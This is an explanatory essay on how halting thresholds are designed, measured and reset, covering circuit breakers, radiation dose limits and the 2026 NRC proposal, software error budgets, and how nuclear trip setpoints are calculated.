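# Thresholds that halt an activity after an incident: how they are set, measured and reset

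## What a halting threshold is and how its parts work together

A halting threshold is a limit, set in advance, that stops or restricts an activity once a crossing is recorded. Such limits apply to nuclear workers' yearly radiation doses, to trading in a falling stock market and, more recently, to AI agents. The most familiar example is the household circuit breaker. It cuts the power to a group of sockets when the current exceeds what the wiring can safely carry, and the power stays off until someone pushes the lever back.

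A standard single-pole breaker in the United States is rated at 15 or 20 amps, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Devices for Household Electrical Safety*. The common thermal-magnetic type has two mechanisms. As Machine Design's *Thermal-magnetic circuit breakers* (2006) explains, a current above the rating heats a strip made of two metals, which bends until it turns a trip bar and opens the circuit. A larger current bends the strip sooner, so a slight overload can run for some time. A short circuit must be interrupted faster, so an electromagnet opens the contacts with no deliberate delay. In a type B breaker, the magnet acts at three to five times the rated current, or 30 to 50 amps for a 10-amp breaker.

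The trip is the moment the breaker opens. The current then drops to zero, which is a normal reading, but the power stays off because the breaker has a latch. A latch keeps a halt in place after the reading returns to normal, until someone resets it. Without one, the strip would cool, the contacts would close on the same fault, and the breaker would trip again.

People now use "circuit breaker" well outside electrical work, for any halting threshold that acts automatically and is built to be reset. A fuse also acts automatically, but it destroys itself in doing so and can't be reset. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same name for an unrelated method of training language models, designed to interrupt a model's internal processing as it begins to produce harmful output.

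### The five parts

Every halting threshold needs a quantity to count, an instrument to measure it, a trip point, a means of stopping the activity and a reset rule. What each part does is easiest to see when that part is missing or wrong.

A threshold can work as designed and still leave people exposed to the danger they had in mind if it measures the wrong quantity. An ordinary 15-amp breaker responds to the total current in the circuit. Someone who touches a live wire while standing on wet ground can die from a current far smaller than 15 amps, which will not trip the breaker. A ground fault circuit interrupter protects against that accident by comparing the current going out with the current coming back and cutting the power when the two differ. It does not protect a person who touches both conductors at once, because the two currents then match.

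An escalator has a red button to stop it but no instrument to detect a trapped rider, so detection depends on whoever is passing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, recounts an accident at Davis station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to show whether the campaign worked, but they show how widely people's responses can vary with the same button. Automatic instruments also fail, so chemical plants commonly arrange their equipment so that a loss of power or signal moves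 the process towards a safe state, as Perez also describes.

The trip point is the measured value that triggers the halt. Without one, somebody has to decide on the day whether a worrying measurement is bad enough to stop the activity. Designers set the trip point short of the safety limit, the true value that must never be reached, because measurements can be wrong and stopping takes time. A circuit breaker, for example, typically needs 30 to 150 milliseconds to extinguish the electric arc between its contacts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, *Limiting safety system settings*, describes a setting at which automatic action will correct an abnormal situation before the safety limit is exceeded.

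The mechanism meant to stop an activity may be too weak to do so. A typical domestic circuit breaker can interrupt a fault of up to 10,000 amps. Above its rated capacity, a breaker may open its contacts while the current continues across the gap as an arc. Wear can also weaken a breaker. Code7700's *Circuit breakers*, a page for pilots, warns that repeatedly resetting an aircraft breaker builds up heat and can fuse it shut, so that it no longer opens.

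That is one reason for the last part, the reset rule, which sets the conditions under which a halted activity may restart. Without one, a halt would either never end or end whenever somebody grew impatient. A letter of interpretation from the US workplace safety regulator (OSHA, 2001) sets out the rule for breakers at work. Nobody may switch a tripped circuit back on by hand until someone has determined that this is safe, and repeated manual reclosing is forbidden. If staff can establish that the cause was an overload (too many appliances, say) and not a fault, the circuit needs no examination, and an untrained employee may reset the breaker once, as long as this exposes nobody to live parts above 50 volts. If it trips again, a qualified person must examine and repair the circuit before the breaker is reset.

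People can also deliberately disable a complete, working threshold. This is called a bypass, and it may be authorised or not. A reactor specification published by the NRC lists "permissible bypasses" for the instrument channels together with the trip settings. Jamming a breaker's lever in the "on" position would be an unauthorised bypass. Manufacturers expect this, so most breakers can still trip internally while someone holds the lever.

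### The true value and the recorded value

A rule with all five parts can still halt the wrong activity or fail to halt the right one, because the limit concerns a true value, such as the actual heat in a wire or dose in a body, while the rule acts on the value the instrument records. The same gap exists wherever people inspect goods against a standard. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), defines an item as conforming when the true value of the property lies within the permitted interval, but the inspector has to decide from a measurement, which is uncertain.

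Two errors are possible. A false trip halts the activity when the true value has not crossed the limit, and a missed trip lets the activity continue when it has.

| | The activity halts | The activity continues |
|---|---|---|
| **True value has crossed the limit** | Correct trip: a short circuit opens the breaker | Missed trip: the contacts have fused and the breaker stays closed |
| **True value has not crossed the limit** | False trip: the harmless surge of a starting motor opens the breaker | Correct running: the lights stay on |

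A threshold can trip falsely because its instrument is faulty, or because a sound instrument measures a stand-in for the thing people care about. *How Does a Circuit Breaker Work?* describes the large, brief current that a motor draws as it overcomes friction at the start. The breaker has to tolerate this surge, but if the surge is slightly too high, the magnetic part trips. Although the magnet has measured the current correctly, current matters only because it heats the wiring, and such a brief surge does little heating.

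Let *x* be the true value, *L* the limit, *m* the recorded value and *T* the trip point. The rule requires a halt when *m* ≥ *T*. A false trip is a halt when *x* < *L*, and a missed trip is a failure to halt when *x* ≥ *L*. Suppose the limit is 100, the trip point is 95 and the instrument can be off by as much as 8 in either direction. A true value of 101 may then be recorded as 94, causing a missed trip, and a true value of 90 may be recorded as 96, causing a false trip. Lowering the trip point to 92 eliminates missed trips caused by measurement error, because a true value of 100 or more can't be recorded as less than 92, but a true value of 85 can now cause a false trip. With a given instrument, moving the trip point reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a more accurate instrument can reduce both.

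False trips are harder to count when the quantity is still changing. A reactor trip that works stops the power from reaching the safety limit, so *x* never reaches *L*, but that doesn't make every such trip false. A trip is false only if *x* would have stayed below *L* without the halt. Nobody observes that, so counts of false trips in these processes rest partly on a reconstruction of what would have happened.

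The two errors usually harm different people. In inspection, the risk of accepting a bad item is called the consumer's risk, and the risk of rejecting a good one is called the producer's risk, terms that ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) uses in its summary. With a halting threshold, a missed trip tends to hurt whoever the limit protects, and a false trip tends to hurt whoever runs the activity. Disputes about how sensitive a threshold should be are often about which of these groups should bear the harm.

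The gap between true and recorded values is widest when the rule counts events. A current heats the strip directly, but an event is counted only if somebody (or some system) detects it, classifies it as an incident, and then enters it in the record on which the rule depends. If an event drops out at any of these steps, the count is the same as if it had never occurred.

### Tripwires, counts and running totals

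Halting thresholds differ in how much has to happen before an activity must stop. A tripwire is a halting threshold crossed by a single event of a named kind. US nuclear regulations, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its federal rules), treat a safety limit as a tripwire. After one crossing, the plant's operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, find and record the cause, and record the basis for the corrective action. If all or part of the process has shut down, the operator may not restart it until the Commission authorises it. A tripwire makes sense where one event is already intolerable or is strong evidence that the protection has failed.

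A rule that counts incidents suits events that are individually weak evidence. OSHA's *Electric Power Generation, Transmission, and Distribution eTool* describes the automatic recloser, a device often fitted to power lines. When a fault causes too much current, the recloser opens, waits for a preset time and closes again. If the fault is still there, it opens again, and after a predetermined number of attempts it locks out and the line stays dead. A branch that brushes a wire and falls clear causes a brief interruption for customers, while a wire lying on the ground leads to a lockout. Because the recloser may re-energise a line while somebody is touching it, OSHA requires crews to switch off reclosing before they do live work on high-voltage lines.

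A cumulative limit applies to a running total, such as the radiation dose a worker receives in a year, so it can be reached without any single large entry. The total must cover a set period, and one option is a rolling window, which always ends at the present, so old entries drop out one by one. The metal strip in a household breaker behaves a little like this, heating up while the current is high and cooling afterwards. A rule that tests each reading separately does not count earlier ones. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, a guide to supervising AI systems in use, warns that under such rules gradual deterioration can stay below every threshold and still do cumulative damage.

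Alarms and throttles are easy to confuse with halting thresholds. An alarm may have a quantity, an instrument and a preset level, but it does not stop the activity. In the chemical plants that Perez describes, the operator's response to an alarm is one layer of protection, and the automatic shutdown is a separate layer, with its own sensors, logic and valves, that covers failures the operator may miss. A throttle slows an activity without stopping it. The Alan Turing Institute lists throttling of requests and system shutdown as separate possible automatic responses. A halting threshold that "restricts" an activity differs from a throttle because it stops one part of the activity completely, as when an employer bars a single worker from a radiation area while the rest of the plant keeps operating.

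### Why people fix the limit in advance, and what it costs them

The most obvious reason to set a threshold in advance is speed. A short circuit can start a fire before anyone finds the fuse box, so the decision about when to cut the power has to be made beforehand and built into the device.

Pressure is a less obvious reason to set a limit in advance, and probably the more important one where people have time to think. People making decisions in an emergency usually have something to lose by stopping, such as a schedule or a day's output. A limit agreed when nothing was at stake protects the decision from those motives if people keep to it, but often they do not. Pilots are required to break off a landing and go around when the approach is unstable. Perez, citing a 2017 project of the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end that way, even though pilots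 know the rule and the aircraft is able to climb away. This suggests that a written limit is not enough, and that compliance depends mostly on taking the act of stopping away from the person under pressure, as a circuit breaker does. However, the figure doesn't show how many of the continued landings were mistakes, and a pilot might reply that experience justified most of them.

The argument from equal treatment does not depend on such figures. A fixed number applies equally to well-connected and obscure operators. Each can know beforehand what will stop them, and an outsider can check afterwards whether it did. Case-by-case decisions are harder to check, because two cases nearly always differ in some way that could justify treating them differently.

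People who rely on a trip point give up judgement about the particular case. Whoever chose the trip point may never have considered the situation the operator faces, and stopping can be more dangerous than continuing. Perez notes that an abrupt halt in a chemical plant can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent, and that the emergency stop on an escalator can injure the people riding it. The Alan Turing Institute makes the same point about AI services, where an unnecessary halt may do more harm than the problem it guards against, especially when time is short. Its example is a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses when the model's confidence falls below 85% or its error rate exceeds 2%. For a patient who needs an answer within minutes and has no doctor at hand, a recommendation made with 84% confidence might be better than none.

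Some of this loss can be avoided without handing the decision back to the person on the spot. The breaker with a slow strip and a fast magnet already allows a modest overload for a time and cuts off a short circuit at once, so an electrician doesn't have to tell the two apart. Manufacturers also sell breakers with higher magnetic settings for circuits where surges are normal. These refinements only help with differences that somebody foresaw. For the rest, the electrical and nuclear rules above keep the halt automatic and leave the judgement to the restart, when there is time to look for the cause and a mistaken delay usually does less harm than a mistaken decision to carry on.

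## Cumulative limits and the period over which they count

A cumulative limit works only if people can add different exposures together and know what period to count. Radiation protection has an established way of adding doses, but the period is less settled. The international recommendation limits the dose over five years as well as over one, while the United States limits it only over one. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed an exception that would let employers use the part of a worker's dose limit left unused in earlier years.

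### Why doses add up

The unit is the sievert, or more often the millisievert (mSv), a thousandth of it. American rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv. The calculation starts from the absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits in a given mass of tissue. Specialists multiply this by a factor for the type of radiation, since some types do more damage than others at the same energy. That gives the equivalent dose to each organ, *H*ₜ. They then weight each organ by its share, *w*ₜ, of the total cancer and hereditary risk when the whole body receives an even dose, and add the results:

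*E* = Σ *w*ₜ*H*ₜ

This sum, called the effective dose, puts exposure of the lungs alone on the same scale as exposure of the whole body.

Radioactive dust that a worker inhales can irradiate the body for years, but US rules count the whole dose in the year of intake. The employer estimates the dose the material will deliver over the next 50 years and adds it to the dose from outside the body, so a running total can include radiation the worker has not yet received.

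Adding doses makes sense if cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level, as regulators assume. Under this linear no-threshold model, a dose *d* adds a risk *kd*, so doses *d*₁ and *d*₂ together add *k*(*d*₁ + *d*₂), whatever their order or spacing. The NRC cites a coefficient of 5 in 10,000 per rem, which it describes as widely accepted and probably conservative. At that rate, 50 mSv (5 rem) adds about a quarter of a percentage point to an American's lifetime risk of dying of cancer, which is already around 20%. If there were a threshold, adding doses would often be pointless, because many small doses spread over time could cause no harm.

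The evidence for the linear model is good at high doses but thin at the doses most radiation workers receive. Among survivors of the atomic bombs, solid cancers rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, researchers are looking for a very small increase over a very large background, as the Columbia University physicist David Brenner explains in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Many risk estimates also assume less risk per unit of dose when doses are small or arrive slowly, so 50 mSv in an afternoon may not be equivalent to 50 mSv over a year. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the model, but the agency kept the linear relationship because it found no alternative with scientific consensus.

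Skin burns and similar tissue injuries do not fit the model. They appear only above a threshold and get worse as the dose increases, and spreading the dose out gives the body time to repair itself. US rules therefore set separate yearly limits for these effects: 500 mSv to the skin or to most single organs, and 150 mSv to the lens of the eye.

### The legal limit and the levels below it

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommends that workers receive no more than 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year. It introduced both limits in Publication 60 and kept them in Publication 103, in 2007. In the US, eCFR's *Occupational dose limits for adults* sets a limit of 50 mSv a year, without a multi-year average.

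The NRC decided against the ICRP's lower average in 1991. It had chosen its own limit so that a worker's risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation. In 2012 its staff proposed preparatory work for reducing the limit, and the commissioners refused. Three petitions in 2015 asked to raise the limit to 100 mSv, which the NRC denied in 2021. Over a 45-year career at the maximum, the US limit would permit 2,250 mSv and the ICRP's would permit 900. In practice, the NRC reports, workers rarely approach even small fractions of the limit.

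When the NRC (2026) announced its latest proposal on 1 July, it stressed that the 50 mSv limit would stay in place. The proposal would change the exceptions to the limit, the reports that employers must file, and the duty to keep doses well below the limit. The public could comment until 31 August, and the new rules could take effect early in 2027.

The employer is legally responsible for keeping workers within the limit. When a worker reaches 50 mSv, the employer must keep that person away from further occupational exposure until the next year begins. This halt is unusual in that much of the burden falls on the person it protects. Unless the employer can find other duties, the worker may lose months of work in return for a small reduction in the risk of a cancer decades later.

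The employer also loses a trained person, often at a bad time, because high-dose work is normally done during maintenance. Some employers therefore set administrative limits below the legal one. Suppose a plant sets its own level at 20 mSv and a welder reaches it in June. The plant's managers can add shielding, give the rest of the job to somebody else, or let the welder finish it, since the law doesn't require a halt until the welder has received another 30 mSv. The employer can lift a halt at its own level, but not at the legal limit of 50 mSv.

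US rules also require employers to take precautions at doses too low to stop anyone from working. Employers must train workers likely to exceed 1 mSv in a year and individually monitor those likely to exceed 5 mSv. Under the NRC's proposal, such steps would form a "graded approach", in which precautions increase as the expected dose nears the limit.

Sharing the work among more people keeps each person under the limit, but on the linear model it does not reduce the expected number of cancers. If a repair involves a total dose of 120 mSv, three workers can take 40 mSv each or six can take 20 mSv each. Only shielding, a quicker repair or a robot would reduce the total dose. A limit on each person's total spreads the risk more fairly, but an employer can comply with it without making the work any safer.

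### Where the period begins and ends

Suppose a worker receives 45 mSv in December and another 45 mSv in January. This complies with a calendar-year limit of 50 mSv because each year's total is 45 mSv, even though the worker received 90 mSv within two months. Under a rolling twelve-month limit of 50 mSv, the worker would reach the limit after the first 5 mSv in January and would stay out until the December doses began to drop out of the count.

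The US dose limit applies over a fixed year. The regulations call this "the year observed by the licensee", meaning the plant or other holder of an NRC licence, and every day must count towards exactly one year. This stops employers from leaving inconvenient days out of the count, but it doesn't stop doses from clustering just before and after one year ends and the next begins.

This gap matters little for cancer, because under the linear model 90 mSv in two months carries the same risk as 45 mSv in each of two well-separated years. The timing of doses does matter for tissue injuries, but 90 mSv is far below the 500 mSv limit for skin. A fixed year is also easier to run, with one sum and one reset date for everybody, whereas a rolling total needs a date for every dose and a fresh calculation each time. The fixed year is therefore a reasonable choice for radiation, though it would be a poor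 one for a hazard that does more harm when exposures come close together.

Under the ICRP's five-year average, a large dose in one year reduces what a worker can receive in the others. A worker who receives 50 mSv in each of two years has used up the whole allowance of 100 mSv and can receive nothing for the next three. If the five years form a rolling window, the first 50 mSv drops out at the start of the sixth year and the worker can return. If they form fixed blocks, the December problem recurs on a larger scale, because a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one block and the first two years of the next, or 200 mSv in four years. Few employers would plan on losing someone for three years, so the average's main effect is probably to keep each year's dose near 20 mSv.

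A limit over a very short period can help detect a problem early. US rules limit a member of the public to 1 mSv a year from a licensed site, and they also limit the dose from external sources in areas open to the public to 0.02 mSv in any one hour. The NRC proposes to delete the hourly limit, though licensees could keep such limits voluntarily. It reasons that even the full yearly dose, received all at once, would have minimal effect on safety, so the yearly limit gives enough protection. That is a good argument about harm but a weaker one about detection, because at 0.02 mSv an hour it takes 50 hours to reach the yearly limit, and somebody who checks the hourly figure can find a badly shielded source long before then.

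The longest counting period is a lifetime. If risk depends only on the sum of all doses, the limit should apply to the lifetime total. The NRC describes its yearly limits as a lifetime total divided into annual portions, because a lifetime's exposure is not practical to measure. NASA, however, does set a career limit for its astronauts. Reaching such a limit ends a career, since past doses never drop out of the count. A lifetime limit also does not restrict how quickly doses add up, so a worker could in principle reach it in one job. It therefore works best alongside a limit on a shorter period.

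### Exceptions written into the rule

US regulations set a lifetime limit on radiation dose only for workers who exceed the yearly limit under a planned arrangement. Since 1991, an employer has been able to plan a "special exposure", which can take a worker to 100 mSv in a year, twice the normal limit. A worker may receive no more than 250 mSv this way over a lifetime, and the employer must first establish the worker's exposure history. Doses above the limit from accidents and emergencies also count toward the 250 mSv.

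No employer appears ever to have used the procedure, because the NRC has received none of the reports it requires. The agency concludes that the paperwork is out of proportion to the risk and probably deters employers. It reports that they instead install more shielding or spread the work over more people, sometimes at considerable cost. The same facts could also mean that the limit worked as intended, since for 35 years the exception was hard enough to use that employers found other ways to do the work. The absence of reports does not show whether the extra cost was worthwhile.

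The proposal would add an easier route, the planned occupational dose limit extension. An employer could let a worker use any part of the yearly limit left unused over the current year and the four before it. When the employer authorises an extension, the worker's five-year total may not exceed 250 mSv and the current year's dose may not exceed 100 mSv. Someone who received 5 mSv in each of the past four years could therefore receive up to 100 mSv this year, although the five-year limit alone would allow 230 mSv. The employer would have to authorise the extension in writing beforehand and inform the worker of the expected dose and its risks, but the draft section does not require the worker's consent. Minors and women who have declared a pregnancy could not take part.

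The five-year condition is weaker than it looks because, as drafted, it applies only when an employer authorises an extension, and because the extra dose does not reduce the ordinary limit in later years. The table is for a worker with no earlier exposure who receives the maximum every year.

| Year | Dose (mSv) | Total for this year and the four before it (mSv) | What permits the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
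| 1 | 100 | 100 | Extension |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | Extension |
| 3 | 50 | 250 | Ordinary yearly limit |
| 4 | 50 | 300 | Ordinary yearly limit |
| 5 | 50 | 350 | Ordinary yearly limit |

Hardly any real worker would accumulate doses this way, because doses are usually so low. Still, 350 mSv is three and a half times the ICRP's recommended five-year maximum, and the employer would have broken no rule.

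The same five-year sum would also determine whether an employer had to report an accidental breach of the yearly limit to the NRC as an overexposure. The employer would have to do so only if the worker's total for the current year and the previous four exceeded 250 mSv. An unplanned dose of 80 mSv after four years of low doses would break the yearly limit but not meet this reporting test.

Cumulative limits usually have an exception for emergencies. The US Energy Department's rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Occupational dose limits for general employees*, exempts authorised emergency exposures from its limit of 50 mSv a year. Japan already had a higher limit for emergency work when the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident began in March 2011. Within days the government raised that limit so that workers could continue on the site, and later withdrew the increase.

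A dose limit can seem meaningless if a government raises it during the first accident large enough to reach it, because the limit has then held only when doses were low anyway. The officials who raise it are under the kind of pressure that a limit fixed in advance is meant to withstand, and the workers took their jobs under the old limit.

Defenders of the increase can argue that maintenance can usually wait or pass to a colleague when a worker reaches the yearly limit, but the damaged reactors could not wait, and leaving them unattended could have exposed many more people. On the linear model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, so the old limit did not divide safe doses from dangerous ones, and somebody might reasonably accept a higher risk to prevent a larger release. Workers still had to stop when they reached the new limit.

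This reply justifies having a high limit for emergencies, but not choosing it during one, when only officials' own restraint controls how high they set it. Japan's rules already contained an emergency limit. Either that limit was too low for a severe accident or the government was wrong to exceed it, and regulators could have debated the question years earlier. The American rules for special exposures require a lot of paperwork, but they set in advance how far a dose may exceed the normal limit and how much of this extra dose one person may receive in a lifetime.

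### Spending the allowance

Software engineers use a similar cumulative limit, called an error budget. Suppose a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the promise allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. While some of that remains, the team can release new versions, each of which might cause an outage. Once the allowance is used up, releases stop until the total downtime falls or a new period begins. The service keeps running, because switching it off would add to the downtime. The team halts releases because it suspects they cause the failures, but this may not prevent more failures if the real cause was something else, such as a broken cable.

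The choice of period has the same effect here as it does for radiation. If failures are counted by calendar month, 40 minutes on 31 January and another 40 on 1 February stay within the limit, but a rolling 30-day window would stop releases a little more than three minutes into the second outage.

The software budget also treats 43 separate minutes of failure at night as equal to a single 43-minute outage on a shop's busiest day, though the first may annoy nobody and the second could cost the shop a great deal of money. A team can correct for some of this by counting failed requests instead of minutes, much as the weighting factors in effective dose correct for the type of radiation and the organ. Each correction depends on knowing how the harms compare. Radiation specialists have decades of studies behind their factors and are still unsure about small, slow doses. Where nobody has that knowledge,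 separate limits for separate harms are safer than one sum, and the radiation rules already set separate limits for skin and eyes.

The other common complaint is that a cumulative limit encourages people to use all of it. In software that is largely the intention, because a team that never uses any of its 43 minutes is probably releasing improvements too slowly, which hurts its users. But a worker has already benefited from any part of the permitted dose they didn't receive. The proposed extension would turn that benefit into a reserve for the employer, built up partly by the shielding and planning that kept earlier doses low. The NRC replies that the yearly limits already allow for the larger risk, so a worker who receives the unused part later is no worse off than the rules always permitted. That follows from the linear model, but it treats a maximum as an entitlement.

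Until now a second rule, known as ALARA, has discouraged employers from using up the allowance. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that employers must not only stay under the limits but also keep pushing doses down to whatever is "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC proposes to remove this rule. Ho Nieh, the agency's chairman, compared it to telling motorists on a road with a limit of 55 miles per hour to drive as slowly as they reasonably can, which leaves them unsure whether to do 50 or 25. He is right about the uncertainty, which makes it hard for a company designing a reactor to know when it has done enough. But a speed limit, unlike the dose limit, does not apply to a running total. The proposed extension would give employers something close to the right to drive at 110 after four years of driving slowly.

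The NRC would accept a calculation in place of ALARA. Its planned guidance would let an employer compare the cost of a precaution with the dose it prevents, valued at $5,200 (in 2014 dollars) per person-rem. One person-rem is one rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. If shielding costs $40,000 and prevents 5 person-rem, it costs $8,000 per person-rem, so the employer could leave it out, provided the workers' doses stay within the limits. This test is certainly clearer than "reasonable", but it also allows avoidable doses whenever preventing them costs more than the set price.

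People close to the industry disagree about whether doses would then gradually rise. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that companies would lose their incentive to keep up the practices that protect workers. In WTOP News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, denies that plants would let doses rise to the limits. The NRC adds that work in high-radiation areas is slower and more expensive, which gives employers their own reason to keep doses down.

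Today's low doses cannot show whether a limit alone would keep doses low, because the NRC attributes them to precautions that generally rest on ALARA, the duty to stay well below the limit. Better evidence may come from the Energy Department, which has already stopped using ALARA. If its workers' doses stay low over the next few years, the case for relying on a limit alone will be stronger.

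## Where to set the trip point

A worker's radiation dose usually rises slowly enough for a manager to stop the job just short of the limit. But a reactor's power can rise by several per cent in a few seconds, and the control rods that shut it down take time to go in. Its trip point therefore has to leave room for that delay and for instrument errors.

Nuclear engineers have a standard method for working out how far below the limit to set the trip point, which they call a "setpoint". The International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body for instrument engineers, publishes the method in *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018). According to the preface, some plants without such a method had chosen setpoints exactly equal to the limit in their licence, so the smallest drift in an instrument put them in breach, and operators filed numerous reports of abnormal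 occurrences. The American regulator, the NRC, endorses the standard in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.105, as one acceptable way to meet its rules, though plants may justify another.

### From the safety limit to the trip point

Suppose a reactor's power must never exceed 112% of its rated value. In the fault the designers have in mind, the power rises by 1 percentage point a second, and the rods stop the rise two seconds after the power reaches the trip point. The power gains 2 points during that delay, so the shutdown must begin by the time the true power is 110%, which engineers call the analytical limit. Babcock & Wilcox's *Instrument Setpoint Methodology Topical Report* (2012), a reactor developer's account of its own method, lists what the delay must include: the instruments' response time, the time the rods take to go in, and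 delays in the physical process itself.

The next step allows for the instrument. Suppose it has three independent sources of random error, which can shift the reading by up to 1, 2 and 2 points in either direction. Engineers square these figures, add them and take the square root:

√(1² + 2² + 2²) = √9 = 3

The instrument also has a bias, an error that always goes the same way, and reads 1 point too low. Engineers add the bias directly, which brings the allowance to 4 points and the trip point to 110 − 4 = 106%. In general,

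*T* = *L* − *rd* − (√(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²) + *b*)

where *T* is the trip point, *L* the safety limit, *r* the rate of rise, *d* the delay, each *e* a random error and *b* the bias.

The random errors combine to 3 points rather than 5, their sum, because independent errors partly cancel. Adding them would be right if all three regularly reached their extremes at the same moment and in the same direction. Squaring the errors gives the larger ones most of the weight. Halving the 1-point error reduces the total only from 3 to about 2.9, while halving one of the 2-point errors reduces it to about 2.4. Babcock & Wilcox ignore any independent random error smaller than a tenth of the others.

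This holds only if the errors are independent. If two components sit in the same hot room, the heat may push both readings the same way, and engineers must add those errors directly before combining them with the rest. Drift, the slow change in an instrument between calibrations, is a harder case. In an NRC example, a manufacturer specifies a drift of 0.25% in six months for an instrument that will run for 24 months. The total drift is √(4 × 0.25²), or 0.5%, if the drift in each of the four periods is independent, but 1% if the instrument keeps drifting in the same direction. The NRC and the industry had long discussed which sum to use, and the answer depends on how each instrument behaves.

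Technicians can remove a known bias when they calibrate the instrument, so the trip point calculation includes only the bias they can't remove. If they know the size of a bias but not its direction, Babcock & Wilcox assume the worse direction.

Engineers estimate the size of each random error, usually from a limited number of tests. The ISA standard calls for a range that they can be 95% confident contains at least 95% of the errors. The confidence requirement makes the range wider for small samples, because ten test readings, for example, can happen to fall close together, and a range covering 95% of them might be too narrow. Where there are too few data for any such estimate, engineers must choose a bounding value and record their reasons.

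Even so, a trip point of 106% does not rule out a missed trip. If the errors follow a bell curve and the range covers 95% of them, about one reading in forty will be too low by more than the allowance. The shutdown would then begin a little above 110%, though a plant doesn't depend on a single instrument. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), a draft that the agency never adopted, distinguishes the setpoint from the "trippoint". The setpoint is the fixed number that technicians choose. The trippoint is the true value at which the channel acts, and it varies with an error that nobody can know exactly.

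That error can be largest during an accident, when the instrument matters most. Technicians calibrate a sensor under normal conditions, but it may have to work in heat and radiation. Babcock & Wilcox therefore include separate error terms for the effects of accident temperatures and radiation, and their trip point has to allow for both even if an accident never happens.

*Safety Limits and Limiting Safety System Settings*, a specification published by the NRC, sets a working plant's reactor to trip at an indicated power of 109%. With calibration and measurement errors added, the true power at the trip could be as high as 112%. The plant's safety analysis assumes that the trip will begin at 112%, so this figure corresponds to the 110% in the example, not to the safety limit. The analysis already accounts for the delay, so the 3 points between 109% and 112% cover only the errors.

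The step that subtracts the delay is also simpler in the example than in practice. One commenter in the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1363* (2021) pointed out that the safety limit often applies to a quantity no sensor can measure directly. Engineers have to calculate that quantity from a model of the accident, and the trip acts on a different one, such as coolant temperature. The NRC replied that both the safety limit and the analytical limit come from a safety analysis outside the scope of the standard. The standard therefore gives a careful method for the last subtraction, but the resulting trip point still depends on the accuracy of the accident model used for the first.

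A long delay can make a safe trip point too low to use. If the power in the example rose by 5 points a second, it would gain 10 points in two seconds, and the trip point would fall to 98%. The reactor would then trip before reaching full power, so the designers would need faster rods or an earlier sign of trouble. The working plant measures neutrons because some surges are too fast for temperature and pressure instruments to detect in time.

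The same plant also has a second trip point that moves. Between about 19% and 100% of rated power, it is set at most 10 percentage points above the current power, so a reactor running at 50% would trip by 60%, long before it reached 109%. The setting falls automatically when the power falls, but an operator has to raise it by hand, so a surge in power can't raise it.

### Choosing between false trips and missed trips

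The calculation gives the highest trip point designers can justify, and they may choose a lower one. Babcock & Wilcox add a margin based on engineering judgement, but warn against setting the trip point so close to normal operation that it causes false trips.

In the example, a reactor running steadily at 100% is 6 points below its trip point. If we ignore the bias and treat the random allowance of 3 points as two standard deviations, which is roughly what covering 95% of errors means, about 1 in 30,000 such instruments would read high enough to trip the reactor falsely. At a trip point of 103%, about 1 in 44 would. Lowering the trip point by 3 points makes a false trip about 700 times as likely, before allowing for any real fluctuation in power.

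A false trip costs the plant its output for hours or days, and the sudden change in temperature wears the equipment. A missed trip may damage the fuel or release radioactive material. The textbook rule for weighing them is to choose the trip point with the lowest expected cost:

*C*(*T*) = *F* × *f*(*T*) + *M* × *m*(*T*)

*F* is the cost of a false trip, and *f*(*T*) is the expected number of false trips per year at trip point *T*. *M* and *m*(*T*) are the corresponding figures for missed trips. The table uses invented frequencies and a cost of $1 million for each false trip.

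| Trip point | False trips a year | Missed trips a year | Yearly cost if a missed trip costs $100 million | Yearly cost if it costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103% | 2 | 0.001 | $2.1 million | $3 million |
| 106% | 0.2 | 0.005 | $0.7 million | $5.2 million |
| 109% | 0.02 | 0.03 | $3 million | $30 million |

If a missed trip costs $100 million, the best of the three trip points is 106%. If it costs $1 billion, the best is 103%, even though the reactor would then halt unnecessarily twice a year. The same reasoning applies to a single worrying reading. Halting is cheaper on average when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *p* is the probability that the activity will otherwise cross the limit, *F* is the cost of an unnecessary halt and *M* is the cost of a missed one. If *F* is $1 million and *M* is $1 billion, that threshold is about one in a thousand, so nearly all the halts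 this rule recommends would be unnecessary.

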